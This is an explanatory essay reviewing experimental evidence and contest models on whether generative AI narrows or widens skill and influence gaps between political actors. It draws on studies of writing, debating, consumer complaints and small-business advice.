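# Does generative AI narrow or widen the gap between skilled and unskilled political actors?

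## What it means for AI to narrow or widen a political gap

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to requests in ordinary language. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A political actor is anyone trying to change votes, opinions or policy, such as a candidate, party, movement, lobby, state or individual citizen. Many kinds of political actor now use generative AI, and some of them write, argue and plan far better than others. Political scientists, economists and campaign professionals disagree about how that gap changes when everyone can use AI. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because people use "narrow" and "widen" to describe changes in different quantities.

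### What the software does for a political actor

Political professionals have so far used AI mostly for office work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants' survey of 213 of its members, 57% said they used AI at work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Asked where it had helped most, 38% named drafting proposals, presentations and internal documents, 37% named summarizing research, news or transcripts, and only 16% named creative content such as videos and graphics. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, found a similar pattern when it surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May 2026. In that survey, 65% used AI for research and 59% for drafting, but only 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters. People who answer surveys about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do, so these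 figures may be too high.

The rarer uses are more novel. Drafting speeches with AI makes existing work faster and cheaper, but a program that can hold thousands of separate conversations with voters has no real predecessor. Synthetic images and voices can also stand in for a person. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes how two long-shot challengers to the US congressman Don Beyer debated an AI avatar of him after he declined to appear.

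### Four gaps

When a tenants' group fights a landlords' association over a rent bill, the skill gap between them is the difference in how well each can do political tasks, such as writing a submission, arguing in a hearing or planning a campaign. The resource gap is the difference in their money, staff, data and organization. An actor's reach, meaning how many people it can get a message to and how often, depends mostly on its resources, though a celebrity may have enormous reach and no staff.

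The next gap is in the quality of output, meaning how good the two submissions are when they reach a legislator, whoever or whatever wrote them. The last gap is in results. For these two, the result is whether the bill passes, while for a candidate it is votes.

Generative AI most directly affects what people produce, and may leave their skill unchanged. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave Argentine adults a business problem to solve. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants, but a sizable gap reappeared once the researchers took the AI away. The tenants may likewise produce a lawyerly submission with AI and still struggle when a committee member asks them a hostile question in person.

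Workplace findings are also hard to apply to politics because experimenters usually give everyone the same task. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that junior and senior people in a real profession do different things, and the same is surely true of political actors. If the tenants' volunteers spend their week on emails while the landlords' lobbyist spends it finding out which committee members are wavering, making the two sides equally good at emails will not change much.

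### Compression and complementarity

Skill compression occurs when a tool narrows differences in performance by helping weaker users more than stronger ones. Complementarity occurs when a tool is worth more to those who already have skill or resources.

Whether AI narrows or widens a gap seems to depend on who supplies the missing expertise. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, sorts earlier experiments this way, with performance gaps narrowing where the AI supplied knowledge that weaker users lacked or where its output was reliably good, and widening or harmful results where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls the ability that matters in those harder cases "AI Interaction Competence", the capacity to direct, evaluate and verify what a model produces.

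AI can narrow and widen the gap at the same time. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that AI reduced the differences in what people could do alone, but that working well with AI was a partly separate skill. A political actor who writes well could therefore lose that advantage and gain a new one in using AI, or someone else could gain it.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

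An examiner can grade a memo, but researchers usually measure persuasion by the persuasive effect, which is how much a message or conversation changes average agreement compared with a control group. They report it in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same proposal again.

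Suppose average agreement ends at 60 among people who talked to a persuader and at 52 among those who had the neutral chat. The persuasive effect is then 8 points. Because people are assigned at random, the two groups start out alike on average. Anything else that changes people's answers, such as second thoughts or answering twice, should affect both groups equally and cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for each person's starting attitude and for the issue, which makes the estimate more precise. They express the remaining uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 6.8 to 9.7 points for elite competitive debaters, around an estimated effect of 8.3.

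An effect of 8 points is an average, which could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't show that 8% of people changed sides or predict how people will vote. Dropouts can also distort it. If bored participants quit conversations with one kind of persuader more often, the results from those who stay will make that persuader look more effective than it was. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants quit their conversations across the four studies, and the researchers checked that uneven quitting could not account for AI's lead over humans.

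The size of AI's effect depends even more on when it is measured. When the same team asked people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The participants were also paid to take part in the conversation. Outside a study, a political actor first has to find an audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure. A modestly persuasive message may well change more minds than a brilliant one if it reaches a thousand times as many people.

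Finally, each conversation had only one advocate, which is rare in a campaign. *Preparing for Generative AI in the 2024 Election*, a 2023 white paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Canes-Wrone and colleagues, noted that direct mail, television and digital advertising had persuasive effects close to zero. It said that campaigns struggle to change minds partly because opponents and the news media reply.

### A small model

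In a hypothetical example, actor A has skill 8 and actor B has skill 4. Without AI, each actor's output equals its skill. The two share influence in proportion to output, so A holds 8/(8 + 4), or 67%, of the influence.

This way of dividing the prize comes from the economics of contests. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, counted election campaigns among such contests, along with wars and lawsuits, and wrote the standard rule as

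p_A / p_B = (C_A / C_B)^m

Here C is what each side puts in, and p is either its share of the prize or its chance of winning the whole of it. Proportional sharing is the case m = 1. Hirshleifer's own proposal was a rule in which the difference between the two sides counts and the ratio does not:

p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C_B − C_A)))

The table applies both rules to three things AI might do. The last column uses k = 0.173 so that A again starts at 67%.

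| What AI does | A's output | B's output | Absolute gap | A's share, ratio rule | A's share, difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| Replaces skill up to level 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 53% | 54% |
| Multiplies both outputs by 1.5 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 67% | 74% |
| Adds 50% to A, costs B 10% | 12 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 77% | 81% |

When AI replaces skill up to level 7, B hands the work over to it and A carries on as before. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) uses the same rule in its model of AI at work, where people delegate a task only if the technology does it better than they can. The result is skill compression. The gap narrows by every measure, and A loses a good deal of influence despite being no less skilled than before.

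When AI multiplies both outputs by 1.5, the absolute gap grows from 4 to 6, but A still holds 67% under the ratio rule. Measures of income inequality can differ in the same way. *Are Fairness Perceptions Shaped by Income Inequality?* (2022) notes that a proportional rise in incomes leaves relative indicators unchanged but can sharply raise absolute ones. One researcher could therefore report that AI had widened the gap between A and B, another could report that it had changed nothing, and each would be correct by their own measure.

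In the bottom row, A gains 50% and B loses 10% by acting on bad advice, so the gap widens on every measure. This can happen only if B misjudges the tool. Benzell and Myers rule that out by assumption, though they acknowledge that some experiments have found people doing worse with AI than without it.

It is not obvious which rule suits politics better. Under the ratio rule, an actor with no output gets nothing, so producing even a passable leaflet helps a lot. Under the difference rule, with the numbers above, B would still hold 20% with no output. That seems closer to a general election, where a party's candidate gets some votes without campaigning. Contests also differ in how strongly they favor the actor with more output. With m = 3, A starts at 89% and compression brings it down to 60%, a much larger drop from the same change in output.

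Two additions make the example more realistic. The first is that output usually needs more than one skill. Suppose output is the square root of writing times judgment, A has 8 in both skills and B has 4 in both, and AI helps only with writing. As the AI improves to level 8, the absolute gap shrinks from 4 to 2.3. Beyond that point both actors use the AI for all their writing, and A's advantage in judgment adds more to output as the writing improves. By level 32 the gap is 4.7, larger than at the start. Benzell and Myers derive the same fall and rise more generally, for people who are strong at both tasks or weak at both. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from an experiment with last year's model. Under the ratio rule, however, A's share drops to 59% and stays there, so whether the gap widens again depends on the measure.

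The second addition is reach. Suppose influence is output times reach, and A can reach ten times as many people as B. A then holds 95% of the influence without AI and 92% after the compression in the second row of the table. A's share falls only slightly because B's writing, though now nearly as good as A's, still reaches far fewer people.

### Why competition matters

In most jobs, the value of a worker's improvement does not depend on how much colleagues improve. A support agent who resolves 50% more customer problems does 50% more good for the company, even if other agents improve too. In the ratio model, however, B can improve by 50% and gain no influence because A improved by the same proportion. Evidence that AI makes weak performers better therefore does not by itself show that it makes weak political actors stronger. They gain influence only if they improve proportionally more than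 their opponents.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues warned that if candidates came to see AI as necessary for a serious campaign, it could raise the cost of entering a race even if it had no net effect on voters.

The contest model fits best where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a race for a seat or a fight over a bill, but it leaves some politics out. A resident who uses a chatbot to write a clear letter about a broken streetlight takes nothing from anybody, and voters may learn something when both campaigns argue better.

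### The three positions

One position is that AI helps the least skilled most, so cheap tools let small campaigns compete with big ones. Scholars of earlier media would call this equalization. *Generative AI in Political Advertising* (LaChapelle and Tucker, 2023) made an early case for it, but cautioned that small teams lack the staff to check what the software writes. A second position is that AI most helps actors who can already tell a good argument or plan from a bad one, because it produces many of both. The third, which the same scholars would call normalization, is that any early advantage for outsiders fades as established actors catch up and then pull ahead, because they have more money, reach and organization to put behind the same tools.

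## The case that AI narrows gaps by helping the least skilled most

The idea that AI helps weak performers most comes from studies of people at work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. A few agents at a time, the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. On average, agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents solved about 30% more, and the weakest fifth solved 36% more. The strongest fifth solved no more than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. After two months on the job, new agents with AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI.

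People who expect AI to help political outsiders think politics will follow the same pattern. A tenants' group whose volunteers have never written a submission to a legislature is like the new support agent, and the landlords' lobbyist is like the veteran.

### How good practice reaches weak performers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant worked by passing on what the best agents did. Its maker trained it on past chats labeled by outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant could pick up habits that good agents would struggle to put into words, such as when to ask one more question before proposing a fix. A novice who follows its suggestions adopts those habits, while a top agent mostly sees methods they already use and may accept a mediocre suggestion because it is quicker than thinking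 of a better one.

The agents' writing changed in a way that fits this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the chats of low-skill and high-skill agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with AI. This rise is larger than it looks, because even the same high-skill agent's chats from before and after getting the assistant have a similarity of only 0.67. Weaker agents also changed their writing more than strong ones did. The researchers treat this as suggestive, since customers may have been asking about different things by then.

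The difference in gains may be even larger in sales, which is closer to politics than technical support is. *Verified, not generated* cites a study in which inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones.

An ordinary chatbot, however, is more likely to pass on political skills that leave a public written record, such as writing speeches, opinion articles and press releases, because it has presumably not learned from private records, such as a lobbying firm's record of which meetings changed a vote. Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* is the best early test of a general chatbot on this kind of writing. In early 2023 they gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, including press releases, short reports and delicate emails. A random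 half got access to ChatGPT between the tasks and finished the second one 40% faster than the others. Experienced professionals who did not know who had used AI graded that half's work 18% higher.

Writers with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale. Those with high grades scored about the same but finished roughly ten minutes sooner.

The participants added very little to what ChatGPT wrote, and their work scored no higher than its raw output. A third of them handed in its first answer unedited. Most of the others made superficial changes, and people who spent longer editing got no better grades. The gap between strong and weak writers narrowed mainly because both were handing in ChatGPT's writing, as in the earlier model where AI replaces skill up to a certain level.

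### Regression to the mean and ceiling effects

Someone who does badly on one task will usually do better on the next, because part of the bad result was bad luck. If researchers sort people by their first score and then give them AI, the lowest scorers will improve most even if the AI is useless. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and researchers can measure it with a control group.

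Among Noy and Zhang's participants without ChatGPT, the correlation between first and second grades was 0.41. A writer who scored one standard deviation below average on the first task would therefore score, on average, only about 0.41 standard deviations below on the second, because of regression to the mean. With ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14. Only the further fall from 0.41 to 0.14 is due to AI, but it removes about two-thirds of the difference that would otherwise have remained.

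The customer-support study had no randomly assigned control group for its main results, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the productivity of strong, middling and weak agents before and after they got the assistant. If regression to the mean explained the results, the strong agents should have got worse, but all three groups improved.

Ceiling effects are harder to rule out. A writer who already scores six out of seven cannot gain two points, so a grading scale may miss real improvement among the best writers. The time savings are also a reason for caution, because strong writers saved about as many minutes as weak ones, and a campaign's best writer may have better uses for the extra time.

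### A test across levels of education

Workplace studies compare people an employer has already selected for the same job, so they leave out most of the variation in a population. Political actors include people with every level of schooling. For the Argentine experiment described earlier, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 and divided them by education. The less educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of any further degree. Grouping people by schooling rather than by an earlier score avoids the problem of regression to the mean.

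Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, along with a report containing text, a table and a figure. They had to work out what was wrong and reply with a solution. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Content counted for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. An AI model graded the replies, and two economics students who graded a tenth of them by hand agreed closely with its scores.

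Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations for the less educated group and 0.834 for the more educated, which reduced the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. Cruces and colleagues found the same narrowing when they looked at content and writing separately, so AI improved more than people's prose. It also helped the less educated group find the root cause of the problem.

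Scores bunching near the maximum do not seem to explain the narrower gap. Among people using AI, only 13% of the less educated scored 9.75 or more out of 10, compared with 21% of the more educated. But 21% is high enough that a harder task might have left a somewhat bigger gap.

Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. Lichtinger doubts that experiments like these show much about overall inequality, but thinks AI could lower the expertise people need to enter a skilled occupation. AI might similarly lower the barrier to taking part in politics for people who would never have written to a legislature or considered running for a local council.

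However, the experiment was easier than politics in an important way, because the researchers had loaded the boss's report into the assistant beforehand, so participants didn't have to decide what information to give it. In trials with university debaters and Kenyan entrepreneurs, who had to make more of their own decisions about how to use AI, stronger participants gained more.

### What remains without the AI

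A political actor who depends on AI is vulnerable in live questioning, or if a model supplier raises its prices or bars political use. To test what people could do without AI, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away right after the main task and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem to the boss, then answer two multiple-choice questions.

On the follow-up test, people who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and less educated people who had used it did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. The gap between the education groups was 0.200 among people who had used AI and 0.300 among those who hadn't, but that difference could easily be chance. Comparing either figure with the gap on the main task would be unfair, because the follow-up was a different test and had a smaller gap to begin with. AI clearly narrowed the gap in the work people handed in,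 but it is unclear whether it narrowed the gap in what they understood a few minutes later.

People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they worked hard themselves. But according to Cruces and colleagues, they did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also put in sustained effort.

The evidence is more encouraging for the support agents, who had months to learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at what happened when the assistant occasionally broke down. During these breakdowns, agents who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than before they first got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely were faster, while those who had mostly ignored them were not. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are noisy.

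However, lasting gains may not go to the least skilled. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could study with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test than students who could not, and part of the advantage remained a week later. Students in the middle of the range improved, while scores at the bottom and top barely changed. AI can thus narrow skill gaps considerably while people are using it, but much less in what they retain.

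### Complaints and coursework

Complaining to a government agency is more like petitioning a legislature than answering customer chats is, and the people complaining have their own money at stake. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analyzed 1.13 million complaints about financial companies that Americans submitted to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. By March 2024, detection software classified 9.8% of new complaints as very likely AI-written. Companies granted some form of relief in 49.3% of these cases, compared with 39.9% for complaints probably written by a person alone.

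People who use AI may differ from those who don't. To isolate differences in AI use that were unrelated to the merits of a complaint, the researchers used local internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate relies on the assumption that these local characteristics affect a company's decision only through AI use. The characteristics did not predict relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports that assumption.

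Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer" because the people who adopted it had complaints that would otherwise have been less likely to succeed. Early use was also highest in areas where more people spoke other languages at home. In separate experiments, participants playing complaint handlers were more likely to grant relief when AI had edited the complaint, even though the facts stayed the same.

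This is good evidence that polished writing helps people who struggle to write, at least while most others are not using AI. It is weaker evidence about a contest like the one over the rent bill, because a bank can compensate one customer without refusing another.

AI may also help some weak writers sooner than others. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Whose ChatGPT?*, examined 1.14 million pieces of coursework at an American university from before and after ChatGPT's release. Students with weaker English backgrounds improved more than their classmates, but among those weaker students, the ones from better-off families improved somewhat more. The study measured features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, not the quality of arguments, and it didn't observe who used AI. Still, AI could close skill gaps among well-off people sooner than gaps between rich and poor.

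### Political opinions

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) apply the question to political writing in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They recruited 2,939 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals, such as mandatory COVID-19 vaccination. Each writer also received a paragraph that AI had generated from their numerical agreement rating, their bullet points or their own full paragraph, and could edit it until it reflected their view. More than 11,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities, from clarity to the writer's apparent income.

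AI made the paragraphs seem 9.5 points clearer on a 100-point scale and 23.4 points more informative. It also made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident on average. Writers whose own paragraphs had put them at the 10th percentile for seeming confident gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. AI also changed weaker writing more on each of the other 24 qualities that run from low to high.

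Part of the contrast between 18.3 and 2.6 is probably regression to the mean. Röttger and colleagues used the same ratings of unaided paragraphs, from about ten readers each, both to rank writers and to measure their gains. A paragraph that its readers happened to underrate would show a large gain whatever the AI did. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings as a whole does not have this problem. It fell from 24.1 to 20.5, about 15%, though some of that may be a ceiling effect, because the average moved closer to the top of the scale. The narrowing looks real, but a good deal smaller than the first contrast suggests.

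AI also made the odds of a writer seeming more educated 5.3 times as high, and the odds of seeming to be a native English speaker 4.1 times as high. If half of readers had taken someone for a native speaker without AI, a 4.1-fold increase in the odds would raise that share to about 80%. For an immigrant tenant writing to a city council, this could matter as much as clearer prose if the council's staff take educated native speakers more seriously.

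The AI-assisted paragraphs also came across as more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities. Some of this similarity comes from the narrower gap in writing skill. But once everyone writes well, readers can no longer learn much about a writer from good writing, and Röttger and colleagues suggest that employers may already be discounting written applications for this reason. Weak writers would still be better off if readers simply stopped caring about style, but worse off if officials started relying on credentials and personal contacts, which established groups have more of.

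A more serious objection is that AI changes what people appear to believe. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme when they used AI. Asked whether they would accept this, they answered 35 out of 100 on average, where 50 is neutral. Yet they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Warning them about this made no reliable difference.

Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. Generating several drafts and automatically selecting the one whose apparent position was closest to the writer's cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers liked these paragraphs less, probably because they also seemed less clear and confident. People with more at stake might edit more carefully. But a professional campaign has staff to catch exaggerated sentences, and a group of volunteers may not, so the exaggeration could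 mostly affect the people whom AI otherwise helps most.

To test whether the paragraphs changed minds, the researchers then had nearly 8,000 new readers rate their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the writers' own. This advantage is small compared with the effects of live conversations, in which AI has out-persuaded expert debaters, but it comes from a single short paragraph.

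The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 2.87 points further than the originals when the AI had greatly altered the impression the writing gave, but were no more persuasive when it had altered that impression little. Röttger and colleagues do not report these results separately for strong and weak writers, but since AI altered weak writing most, weak writers probably received more than their share of the gain. They may lose some of that gain if they tone the text down to match their real views, because readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find that writer more confident and knowledgeable.

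## The case that AI widens gaps by rewarding judgment

In most of the experiments that found narrowing, people could hand in what the AI had written, but much of politics doesn't allow that. A tenant testifying on a rent bill has to answer whatever the committee asks, and a challenger with twenty AI suggestions for winning a district has to pick the two or three that suit it. The case that AI complements skill, and so widens gaps, rests on tasks like these.

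### A debating competition

The trial closest to politics took place at a student debating competition in spring 2023. In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) had 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities debate one-on-one about policy questions such as whether the state should set housing prices. Everyone debated the first round without AI to establish a baseline score. A random half then got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it for the remaining rounds, while the other half could use only ordinary internet sources. Each debater had three minutes to open and two to rebut. Three expert judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, scored a recording of each debate on clarity, evidence, rhetoric, refutation and strength of argument.

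Students with ChatGPT scored 2.2% higher on average than those without, a difference that could easily be chance. But among students who had scored in the top half in the first round, those with ChatGPT did 5.2% better. Students in the bottom half gained nothing. The 21 students on merit scholarships gained about 12%, compared with less than 2% for everyone else.

Roldán-Monés thinks the stronger students were better at getting useful material out of ChatGPT and at telling good evidence from bad. The judges' scores on individual criteria fit this explanation. Students without scholarships improved only in clarity, which depends largely on how a speech is organized, while scholarship students improved on the other four criteria. However, the scholarship students had debated no better than the others in the first round, so ChatGPT created a gap in debating performance rather than widening an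 existing one.

All of this rests on very few people, and only about nine scholarship students had ChatGPT. The top half's larger gain is clear in the simplest analysis, but it is significant only at the 10% level once Roldán-Monés adjusts for students' backgrounds. Top-half students with ChatGPT were also not reliably more likely to win their debates. Before the study, 49% of the top half had used ChatGPT, compared with 32% of the bottom half, and 20 minutes of training may not have made up the difference. The software was about four months old and ran on GPT-3.5. The results also conflict on whether ChatGPT does more for the side with better evidence, since a table shows gains only for debaters on that side and a chart shows gains only for their opponents.

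### Business advice in Kenya

Stronger evidence comes from *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a larger trial in which participants had their own money at stake. The researchers gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a WhatsApp adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the other half a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned afterwards. Owners could ask the AI about anything, from crop pests to customers who would not pay, and it usually answered with three to five suggestions.

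Over the following two months or so, the AI had no detectable effect on average revenue and profits. But in the published version, Otis and colleagues report that businesses that had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse than similar businesses without the AI, while those above the median may have gained over 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After correction for testing several hypotheses at once, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. The difference between the two groups also met that threshold.

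Struggling and successful owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar subjects. The researchers trained a program to guess an owner's group from either the owner's questions or the AI's answers, and it did no better than chance with either. The groups differed in which of the AI's roughly two dozen suggestions they acted on. With the AI, struggling owners became more likely to report advertising or cutting prices, which cost money whether or not they bring in customers. Successful owners more often reported changes specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories at an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. A political novice might similarly follow generic advice, such as posting more on social media, that may not help their particular campaign.

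Otis and colleagues proposed this explanation after they had their results, and it was not their first. In a February 2024 draft, they concluded that weak businesses did worse because they sought help with harder problems, but they later dropped that idea.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of judgment and resources. The researchers sorted owners by revenue and profit, but a business may earn little because its owner chooses badly or because it has little capital and a poor location. An owner with savings can survive a failed discount and afford to try more ambitious suggestions. A trial with candidates would have the same problem, which matters because training might help a candidate who lacks judgment but would do much less for one who lacks money.

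### Outsiders at a trading firm

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI lets people do work from another occupation. At IG Group, a British online trading firm, 78 employees planned and then wrote an article for the company's website, some with AI and some without. The participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, 26 marketing specialists who did not, and 40 technologists, such as software developers and data scientists, according to Rand (2026) in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*.

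Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports that AI erased the gap in planning between analysts and two groups of outsiders, marketing specialists and technologists. Without AI, the analysts' plans averaged 3.82 out of 5, while those of both outsider groups averaged about 3.0. With AI, all three groups averaged between 4.05 and 4.18. In writing, marketing specialists with AI scored 3.92, almost the same as analysts with AI, but technologists scored about 3.4 with or without it.

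In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) blame the technologists' editing. Bojinov worked on the experiment. Technologists cut what they saw as marketing spin, made articles too short to do well in search engines and removed the lines urging readers to act. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. But according to Harvard Business Review, many technologists simply pasted in the AI's suggestions, so bad editing cannot be the only cause.

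It would help to know how the AI's raw drafts would have scored. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, raw output did as well as edited work. If that was also true at IG, some technologists could have matched the marketers by leaving the drafts alone, and their mistake was to edit them according to their own taste.

The groups were small, and the results are stronger evidence that AI narrows gaps only so far than that it widens them. AI also cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22, which could matter to a short-staffed campaign that needs a lot of adequate text.

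### A discredited study

Until 2025, people could also cite a well-known paper by an MIT doctoral student, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which claimed that an AI tool for discovering materials helped the best scientists much more than their colleagues. MIT then declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists named in the paper's acknowledgments, added that nobody should rely on its findings.

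The paper provides no evidence on whether AI widens gaps among scientists, and neither do the many articles that repeated its results. Nobody has shown the opposite, either. Losing the paper matters because few studies already supported the case that AI widens gaps. Charter, a publication about work, had covered the paper. When it reviewed the remaining evidence, it knew of only a few studies in which AI widened gaps, including the debating and Kenyan trials.

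### Does the type of task decide?

To reconcile these trials with the ones that found narrowing, several researchers have proposed that AI narrows gaps where people can use its output as it stands and widens them where people must choose among its suggestions or respond live. Rembrand Koning, who worked on the Kenyan trial, told Charter that the effect depends on whether AI produces the outputs of a job or the inputs to it. Ben Weidmann of the Harvard Skills Lab expects skilled people to gain most in jobs that offer many possible paths.

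The rule fits the support agents, Noy and Zhang's writers, the debaters and the Kenyan owners, but its proponents devised it to explain those same results, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The IG experiment is a better test, and the rule does only moderately well on it. A plan is an input to an article, yet AI closed the gap in plans and left one in the finished articles. *Hou et al.*, a study of design work cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), points the other way: AI made everyone more creative at brainstorming, but when people used it to execute a design, it helped only novices and slowed experts down. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, participants had to diagnose a failing business, which takes judgment, yet AI narrowed the gap between them.

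A better rule may be that AI widens gaps when users have to supply knowledge it lacks. IG's technologists did not know what makes a marketing article work. The Kenyan AI adviser had no information about a shop except what the owner typed in, so the owner had to judge whether a discount made sense there. Cruces and colleagues, by contrast, had already given their assistant the relevant report.

Even so, skilled people don't always know when AI will help them. In a 2023 experiment that MIT Sloan describes, consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities did 19 percentage points worse, and even highly skilled workers could not easily tell where those abilities ended. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they had expected to be faster.

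### Sorting political tasks

The table applies the revised rule to five political tasks. The last column is a prediction, based mostly on studies of other kinds of work.

| Task | What AI supplies | What the person must add | Likely effect on the skill gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | A finished text | A check of the facts | Narrows |
| Policy leaflet | A finished text and a choice of messages | Knowledge of the readers | Narrows among people who know the readers |
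| Live debate | Arguments and practice beforehand | Selection, memory and quick replies | Narrows for openings, may widen for rebuttals |
| Strategy | Many plans of mixed quality | A choice, and the means to carry it out | Widens |
| Coalition building | Research and draft agreements | Trust, and a sense of what others will accept | Changes little |

The row on press releases is the safest because Noy and Zhang tested them directly. With leaflets, the amateur may be the one with the relevant knowledge. A volunteer who has lived in the district for twenty years is like IG's marketing specialists, who knew what good content looked like and needed help only with the writing, while a consultant from the capital may be more like the technologists.

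In a debate, AI can write the whole opening statement, and the rules of the Spanish competition let students read theirs from a screen. Rebuttals can't be fully written in advance because they depend on what the opponent has just said. This no longer gives skilled debaters an advantage in written exchanges, where AI can answer immediately and has out-persuaded experts, but a candidate on stage still has to think of a reply and deliver it.

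Campaign strategy most resembles the work studied in the Kenyan trial, but it is harder to learn than running a shop. A shopkeeper who cuts prices can see within weeks whether sales have risen enough to make up for it, but a candidate gets one result, on election night, and can't tell which of many decisions caused it. Weak strategists will therefore be slow to learn which AI advice to distrust.

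AI may matter too little in coalition building to change the gap between skilled and unskilled organizers much. A union leader's decision to back a tenants' bill depends partly on whether the tenants' organizer has kept earlier promises, and AI cannot supply that history. But if AI makes both sides' press releases and leaflets equally good, skill at building coalitions will decide more contests.

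AI could also draw more people into politics without making them better at it. In business, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites evidence that AI especially encouraged people without managerial experience to start companies. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that AI led more people to start ventures alone, but the most successful ventures still mostly had teams.

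### Have newer models and agents moved the line?

The debaters and the Kenyan owners used models from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far better. How much the improvement helps weak users depends on which suggestions get better. In Koning's example, six of ten pieces of advice are terrible, two are neutral and two are good. If each terrible one costs a business 5% and each good one adds 10%, an owner who picks at random loses 1% on average, while an owner who always recognizes a good one gains 10%, a gap of 11 points.

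If a better model gave six good suggestions, two neutral and two terrible, the random picker would gain 5% and the discerning owner would still gain 10%, so the gap would fall to 5 points. It would return to 11 only if good suggestions became worth 25% each. The gap narrows when a model gives less bad advice and widens when its best advice becomes more valuable. Newer models probably do both. Bad choices seem to have caused the weaker Kenyan businesses' losses, so a current model might well prevent those losses even if the stronger businesses stayed ahead.

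AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, could make some of a campaign's decisions. An agent working for a challenger might look up turnout in each precinct, draft ten messages, test them and drop the ones that fail. The challenger would then need less judgment, at least on questions that public data and quick tests can settle.

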